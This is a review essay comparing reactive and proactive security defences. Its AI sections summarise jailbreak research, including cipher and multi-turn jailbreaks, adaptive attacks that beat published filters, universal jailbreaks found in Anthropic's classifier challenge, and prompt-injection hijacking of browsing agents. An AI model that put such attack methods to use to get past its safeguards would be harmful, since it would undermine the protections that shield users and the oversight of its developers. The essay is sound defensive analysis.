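Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose watching for new jailbreaks and updating the defence soon after each one appears, instead of trying to build a model that resists them all. They doubt that a fixed defence will hold, because attackers publicly broke one of the best defences for language models within hours of its release. They also note that in computer vision, thousands of papers on similar attacks over a decade had produced only "limited progress", in the words of the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

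They built a benchmark from six kinds of jailbreak. One kind writes the request in cipher, and another leads up to it gradually over several turns. For each kind they also made a variant, such as a different cipher, to imitate attackers who modify a known trick. The defence was a filter, a language model that checks each prompt before the main model answers. They tested the filter with three main models.

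The defender sees one successful example of each kind and multiplies it in three steps.

1. Another language model summarises the strategy behind the example.
2. It writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things, about 1,000 for each kind.
3. The defender retrains the filter on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, and sets its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before.

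After this retraining, the share of successful attacks, averaged over the three models, fell by 99.6% for the original kinds and by 93.6% for the variants, which Peng and colleagues report as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. They add that this increase may have been small partly because the filter was trained on harmless prompts from the same collection that they used to test it.

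When the defender only repeated the one example she had seen, 12% of later attacks succeeded, averaged over the original kinds and the variants. With about 1,000 new prompts generated for each kind, about 1.3% succeeded. If a spam filter treats every spelling of "cheap" as a separate word, a defender who blocks only what she has seen never catches up. The generated prompts let a jailbreak filter learn what jailbreaks of one kind have in common, so one observation protects against many attacks that nobody has tried yet. This step is proactive because the defender imagines future attacks, but she starts from a real one, which makes her less likely to train on attacks that don't exist. However, Peng and colleagues found that some generated prompts no longer followed the original strategy.

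Other ways of using the examples worked less well. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the jailbreaks. This cut attacks of the original kinds by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the retrained filter did.

### Detection and delay

The benchmark assumes that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, but not in time to stop the answer. A separate program did this by judging which answers were harmful. Real companies may miss some jailbreaks or find them late, so the defence may do worse in practice even if the update itself works well.

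In an invented example, a filter trained in advance lets through 4 of every 100 attempts of any kind. A reactive filter lets through every attempt of a new kind until it is updated, and 1 in 100 after that. Over 1,000 attempts of one kind, the filter trained in advance lets through 40. The reactive filter lets through about 11 if the update comes after the first attempt, about 40 if it comes after the thirtieth, and about 109 if it comes after the hundredth. If attackers switch to a new kind every 100 attempts, the reactive filter has to be updated within about three attempts of each switch to do as well as the other. Slow detection therefore lets through a larger share of attempts when attackers switch more often.

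Peng and colleagues list other conditions for rapid response to work in practice. It suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the defender can repair the filter before the harm adds up. They say it may be inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause substantial harm, which is close to Barth and colleagues' exception for catastrophic attacks. Rapid response also works better if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and report them, for instance in return for a reward.

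The attackers in the benchmark didn't respond to the updates. Peng and colleagues wrote the variants beforehand and trained one filter on all six kinds at once. They didn't search for prompts that would get past the retrained filter or try a seventh kind. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design new strategies to exploit it, and leave this to future research. An attacker could also try to poison the filter by submitting jailbreaks that resemble ordinary questions, so that it learns to refuse harmless users.

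### Attackers who adapt to a fixed filter

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested how 12 recent defences hold up when the attacker responds to them. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and put considerable computing and human effort into improving them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

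The defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked had originally been tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches. Rapid Response also used prepared attacks, so the low attack success rates it reported may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the updated filter. But Nasr and colleagues kept each defence fixed while they improved the attack. A defender who kept updating might have blocked some of the attacks, or might only have given the attacker a new filter to break each time. The results from Nasr and colleagues therefore weaken confidence in many fixed defences but don't show how much updating would help.

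Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had better results with a defence trained in advance. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described it in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025; Sharma also co-wrote the Rapid Response paper. They wrote a set of rules, the "constitution", defining which content is allowed and which is forbidden. They had a language model use these rules to generate many example prompts and answers, some rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two filters on the examples, one for the user's prompts and one for the model's answers.

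They invited people to attack an early version of the filters and look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. That version refused too many harmless requests, so they built an improved one and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The improved filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

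The two tests support different conclusions because the human attackers could adapt but faced a version too strict for practical use, while the improved version had faced only generated prompts. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for several days in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters had not ended the arms race, but they had greatly increased the effort needed to break through, as Biggio and Roli expect of a proactive defence.

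This defence is also partly reactive, because the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters when someone finds a new kind of jailbreak. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had found ways past filters that checked answers in isolation. The designers had to change the filter's input, much as the designer of a spam filter has to add a feature when spellings keep changing.

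### A contest on equal terms

Of these experiments, only the border simulation gave a learner and a planner the same resources against an attacker who responded to both. None of the experiments on classifiers or language models did this.

| Experiment | Approach tested | Does the attacker respond to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Border patrols | Planning, learning and mixtures, with equal patrols | Yes, by a simple rule |
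| RAD, with automated attacks | Planning | Yes, in simulation, while the designer trains the filter |
| Android malware | Retraining on real or imagined alterations | No |
| Rapid Response | Learning from one example of each kind | No |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Fixed defences | Yes |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Planning | Yes, when people attacked it |

A contest in defending language models would give two teams the same staff and computing power. The proactive team would use all of its resources to train its filter before release. The reactive team would release a simpler filter and keep most of its resources for finding jailbreaks and updating the filter. The attackers would know both methods, see every update, and be free to move to new kinds of jailbreak. The organisers would have to count the attacks that succeed before anyone detects them, since leaving these out would hide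 the main disadvantage of reacting.

A third team could split its resources, since the border simulation suggests that a combination may do best when the planner's information is good but imperfect. The ranking could also change with the budget. The learner beat the planner with two patrols for 20 zones but lost with eight, so a contest at a single budget could easily favour one side by accident.

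## Evidence from organisations and deployed systems

Hospitals, government agencies and internet companies have defended real systems for years, and some have records of how well their defences worked. No experiment assigned them to reactive or proactive defence, so differences in their results may have causes other than the timing of their defences.

### Hospitals that invested before and after a breach

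Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 US healthcare organisations using security data for 2005 to 2009. They counted investments in tools such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detectors as proactive if the organisation made them before a breach, and as reactive if it made them in response to one.

They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which medical researchers often use to compare how long patients survive under different treatments. The hazard is the rate at which organisations fail at a given time, among those still at risk:

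hazard at time t = h₀(t) · e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a reference organisation, which can vary over time in any way, and the x's are features such as size and investment. Each time an organisation is breached, the method compares its features with those of every organisation then at risk. If the breached organisations tend to have invested less, the estimated β for investment is negative. Organisations that were never breached still contribute to the estimate, because they are in the comparison group each time another one is breached.

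The factor e^β is called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.96 means that each extra unit of investment is associated with a 4% lower failure rate, so ten extra units are associated with a rate about a third lower (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

In one version of the analysis, Kwon and Johnson multiplied each tool's price by the size of the organisation. For 1,000 users, intrusion detection would cost about $354,500 over three years and encryption about $24,000. The table gives this version's results, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

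| Investment | Hazard ratio per extra unit | 95% confidence interval | Hazard ratio under a breach law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reactive | about 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.04 | 1.02 |

Kwon and Johnson found that proactive security investment was associated with fewer failures, while reactive investment made no measurable difference. After factoring in the costs of disclosing breaches, they concluded that proactive investment was also more cost-effective. The effect was larger across whole states than within single organisations, which suggests that one hospital's security also helps others in the same state.

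The last column shows that most of the benefit of proactive spending disappeared when outside pressure forced the investment. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, explains that an organisation under a legal mandate may buy what the rules require without analysing its own threats. The law didn't do harm overall, since organisations subject to it had a much lower failure rate to begin with.

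The evidence that proactive spending beats reactive spending is weaker than it may appear from the table. The two confidence intervals overlap, and if the estimates are independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if the two kinds of spending worked equally well. In another version of the model, a simple marker for proactive investment has a hazard ratio of 0.056, meaning a 94% lower failure rate. It's hard to believe that the timing of a purchase alone could have so large an effect.

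### Why the hospital study does not test the theorem

An organisation can make a reactive investment only after a breach, so the organisations that did so had already shown that they were vulnerable, perhaps because of careless staff or old equipment that no purchase would fix. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for the fact that organisations choose their own investments, but such a correction is only as good as its assumptions about how they choose.

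Kwon and Johnson's study also defines "reactive" differently from Barth and colleagues. If a hospital buys a filter after reading about an attack on another hospital, Kwon and Johnson count it as proactive because it has had no breach of its own, whereas for Barth and colleagues it is reacting to an observed attack. Much of the investment that did well in the study may therefore have been reactive in the second sense. Waiting for one's own breach and then fixing that hole is closer to the short-sighted bug chasing that Barth and colleagues also reject.

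Several of the theorem's conditions were missing too. A hospital can't easily recover the money it spent on an encryption licence and spend it elsewhere. Hospitals also had very few rounds to learn from. According to a later study by Angst and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach between 2005 and 2010, about a tenth of their sample. The corrected bound for a system with two edges becomes useful only after about 435 attacks.

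Johnson presented the study as an answer to people who would wait to see attacks before allocating effort. In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, he wrote that they overlook how much an organisation learns by searching for its own weak points. This is a reasonable objection to the 2010 model, whose defender learns only when attacked. But the study measured purchases and breaches, not what organisations learned.

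A defender who waits for incidents can also fail to notice them. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulated organisations that invest in incident response only after the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. The simulation showed a loop that keeps managers unaware of their risks. Suppose a firm suffers ten incidents a month, notices two, and will invest only when it notices five. If incidents double, it notices four and still doesn't invest. This problem doesn't arise in the 2010 theorem, which assumes that the defender sees every attack.

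Healthcare organisations still seem better prepared to react than to plan. Health-ISAC's *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity* describes a 2025 survey that scored them against a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They covered 85% of the measures for responding to incidents but only 64% of those for identifying risks.

### When more security tools did not mean fewer breaches

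*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found 938 breaches. About 2% of hospitals had a breach in an average year. The study measured security investment by counting how many kinds of security tool each hospital used, up to ten.

The researchers suspected that some hospitals buy security mainly for show. They called these hospitals symbolic adopters, and those that build the tools into their daily work substantive adopters. Because a hospital's type can't be observed directly, they used a growth mixture model, which assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own curve of breach risk over time. The model estimates the curves and the probability that each hospital belongs to each group.

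The risk of a breach rose steeply over the years in one group of hospitals, but levelled off after 2006 in the other. The first group had more small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals and fewer teaching hospitals. This mostly matched the researchers' expectations of symbolic adopters, although they had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters too.

Before Angst and colleagues separated the groups, each extra security tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the figure rose slightly every year. They had predicted the opposite. To check whether breaches were causing the purchases, they compared tools in one year with breaches in later years, and the reverse, but the results barely changed. They suggest that publicity about new security may attract hackers, and that staff may make mistakes while they learn a new system. Detection could also explain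 part of the association, because a hospital with better tools finds breaches that another would miss, and the study could only count breaches that became public.

Angst and colleagues conclude that security investment works better for substantive adopters, but their coefficients give this limited support. The change in odds for each extra tool, calculated from those coefficients, is as follows.

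| Group | 2005 | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 46% higher | 58% higher | 72% higher |
| Symbolic | 11% lower | 13% higher | 43% higher |

The trend is worse for symbolic hospitals, but in every year an extra tool was associated with a larger increase in the odds of a breach at substantive hospitals. The 2005 estimate for symbolic hospitals is very imprecise. The growing gap in breach risk between the groups comes mainly from their separate curves, and the model used the breach records to form the groups. The label "symbolic" is an interpretation of which hospitals fell into that group, since the researchers had no measure of how hospitals actually used their tools.

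The two hospital studies also disagree about how many hospitals had a breach. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues counted 515, compared with Kwon and Johnson's 234. Angst and colleagues think their count is higher because they attributed a breach in a health system to every member hospital, since most hospitals share patient records across their system. Breaches are so rare that this choice could easily affect the results.

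Angst and colleagues' analysis suggests that proactive investment helps only substantive adopters. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, an eight-year study of 260 listed US firms, similarly found that security measures may not prevent breaches unless people in the firm are also more aware of threats. These results weaken the case for a simple rule to buy early, but they don't support waiting either.

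### A required minimum of 2%

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) uses a simulation to study what governments should require. Ransomware gangs attack companies, and in each round a company can invest in security, buy insurance or do nothing. A company that loses pays a ransom and the cost of recovery. The gangs can use their profits to pay for more attacks.

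Companies lost everything in all 100 runs when they made their own choices. When they had to spend at least 2% of their wealth on security in each round, attacks soon stopped and they kept part of their wealth, but a 1% minimum didn't save them.

The companies in the voluntary version are reactive and short-sighted. Each one estimates its risk from the share of companies robbed in the previous round and minimises its expected loss for the next round only, so it has no reason to consider that a ransom paid today helps a gang attack another company tomorrow. After an attack, a company worth $1 billion would pay about $2 million in ransom and $3 million for recovery, while spending 1% of its wealth on security would cost $10 million. A selfish company therefore often does best to spend little or nothing on security. The 2010 model has only one defender, so it can't represent this problem.

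Hastings and Sethumadhavan took many of their inputs from published data:

- an industry report supplied the number of gangs (50) and of attacks by each gang (100 a year);
- the sizes of the companies follow the revenues of the world's 1,000 most valuable listed firms;
- ransom and recovery costs come from an industry survey, which also found that companies stopped 28% of ransomware attacks before the gang encrypted their data;
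- companies spend about 1% of their resources a year on security, according to industry figures;
- gangs spend about a third of what they earn, based on estimates for a gang called Conti.

The data don't show what spending 2% of wealth would achieve. Hastings and Sethumadhavan assumed that the chance of stopping an attack follows a curve with diminishing returns, erf(25x), where x is the share of wealth spent and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. They chose 25 so that the curve passes through the one known point, a 28% chance when 1% is spent.

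The result depends heavily on this curve. If p is the average chance of stopping an attack, a gang expects to earn (1 − p) times the ransom and spend 0.857p times the ransom, so attacks are profitable only while p is below about 0.54. A third of each year's spending carries over to later rounds, losing 40% of its value per round, so a company that spends the same amount every year has 1.5 times its yearly spending in effect. By the published formulas, steady spending of 1% gives p = 0.40, which leaves attacks profitable, and 2% gives p = 0.71, which makes them unprofitable.

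However, Hastings and Sethumadhavan say that steady spending of 1% should maintain the observed 28%, not 40%. If the curve is adjusted to match, 2% gives about 0.53, which is slightly too low to stop attacks.

The game also favours the minimum by stopping after 50 rounds in a row without an attack. By then, a company that has paid 2% a round has about 36% of its wealth left (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the game continued with the minimum in force, the company would keep spending until almost nothing remained. Without the minimum, companies took about 500 rounds to lose half of their wealth, which is about 500 years because the inputs are yearly figures.

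These losses occur because nobody in the main model earns anything. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% a round, companies grew richer despite the ransoms, even though their security fell to zero. They draw no strong conclusions from that version and don't claim that the model closely matches the real world. The simulation makes it plausible that weak defenders can finance attacks on everyone else, but it doesn't show that 2% is the right minimum.

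### Patching what attackers already use

Software vendors publish far more vulnerabilities than most organisations can fix quickly. One option is to prioritise by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. This rating is a forecast of danger made before anybody has seen an attack. The reactive alternative is to start with the flaws attackers are already exploiting.

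Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested severity scores with a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. The doctors compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of similar people without the disease. Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that they had not. Suppose 90 of 100 exploited vulnerabilities have a high score, but so do 88 of 100 comparable unexploited ones. The score would then barely help predict which vulnerabilities attackers will use.

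They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. The existence of a published demonstration of an attack was a much better guide, and fixing flaws whose exploits were for sale on black markets reduced risk the most. Both are evidence of what attackers can already do, and some of this evidence appears before anyone has been attacked. Data on exploitation are incomplete, though, because a security company can only count the attacks its products detect.

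In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a reactive rule compulsory for federal civilian agencies. *BOD 22-01* set up a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear fix. In the directive as it stood in March 2025, agencies had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. If they couldn't fix it in time, they had to take the affected equipment off the network. CISA (2021) strongly recommended that private businesses and state and local governments prioritise the same flaws.

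CISA justified the rule on the grounds that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, which is fewer than about 6,400 of the roughly 160,000 on record. An agency that fixed all of them in order of severity would therefore spend most of its effort on flaws nobody had attacked. CISA also noted that some of the worst attacks combined several flaws, including ones rated medium or low, which a severity rule would have left until later.

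An attack on anyone triggers the rule, not only an attack on the agency itself. If attackers exploit a vulnerability at a hospital in one state, an agency in another can fix the same vulnerability in its own systems before they attack there. The first victims don't benefit, but everyone else gets a warning, which the defender in the 2010 model never gets.

The faster an attack spreads, the less the warning helps. Suppose an agency takes two weeks to fix a listed flaw. Its chance of being hit in that time is about 1.4% if attackers hit one in a thousand vulnerable organisations each day, and about 25% if they hit one in fifty. Agencies have also missed deadlines, taking two years to meet an earlier one of 45 days, according to the technology news site The Stack.

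Attackers often move faster than either deadline. According to CISA, 42% of exploited vulnerabilities were used on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. Google's Mandiant later estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. That estimate draws on Mandiant's own investigations and public reports, so it covers only exploitation that somebody detected and dated.

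AI can shorten the time further by turning a description of a flaw into a working attack. Richard Fang and colleagues tested this on 15 real vulnerabilities in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). An agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of them when it had the published description and only 7% without it. The test was small, and because it used an older model, it probably understates what attackers can do now. The result suggests that publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. An organisation that waits for evidence of exploitation before acting will then often be too late for flaws in systems exposed to the internet.

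CISA combines reactive and proactive defence. The directive leaves agencies' other duties in place, including the duty under an earlier order to fix critical and high-severity flaws on internet-connected systems. CISA also warns that attackers may later exploit a flaw even if there is no evidence of exploitation today.

### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla described how Facebook dealt with spam, fake accounts and stolen logins. The system checked every action on the site as it happened, making 25 billion checks a day in March 2011. They treated defence as a repeating cycle of attack and response, in which Facebook tried to shorten the time before a defence was in place and lengthen the time before attackers found a way around it.

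Suppose a defender takes two hours to detect an attack and another hour to respond, and attackers then need 21 hours to find a new method. Users are exposed for 3 hours out of 24. If attackers need only three hours to adapt, users are exposed half the time, although the defender reacts just as quickly. A reactive defence therefore needs to be hard to work around as well as fast.

Facebook was an unusually good setting for reactive defence. It saw a huge number of attacks, most did limited damage, and it could change its classifiers without waiting for users to install anything. But the description comes from Facebook's own engineers, who believed the system had helped make the site safer. They did not compare it with a defence designed further in advance, and outsiders could not check how many attacks it missed.

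### What AI companies report

AI companies test their models before release and prepare to react afterwards. In May 2025, Anthropic described three parts of the stricter protections it was introducing for its Claude Opus 4 model. Filters trained in advance make jailbreaks difficult. Monitoring, a bug bounty (payment for people who report flaws) and information from outside specialists help Anthropic find the jailbreaks that still work. It then trains a new filter on generated variants of each one, much as in the Rapid Response experiment. Anthropic said it believed it could repair jailbreaks quickly this way, but that is not a measured result.

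In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar process for prompt injection. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that can read web pages and e-mails and act for the user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find injections that worked against the agent. When the attacker found a new kind, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it and released an update. OpenAI called this a rapid response, but it responds to attacks the company made itself, so it is mostly proactive by the definitions used for Barth and colleagues' theorem. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

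Outsiders have checked some of these defences. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown security flaws that remained despite the company's own testing before release. It combined them with a prompt injection to take control of the agent about half the time. By its own account, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the testers had reported them in full, and an attacker would have kept them secret.

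The attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on published defences are a partly independent check. Several of the researchers worked at AI companies, but they attacked defences designed by others.

To judge how well reacting works in these systems, outsiders would need to know how many harmful answers attackers obtained before the company noticed each new method, and how long each repair lasted. Only the companies hold these records, and their public accounts don't give the numbers. Even the companies can count only the attacks they eventually discovered.
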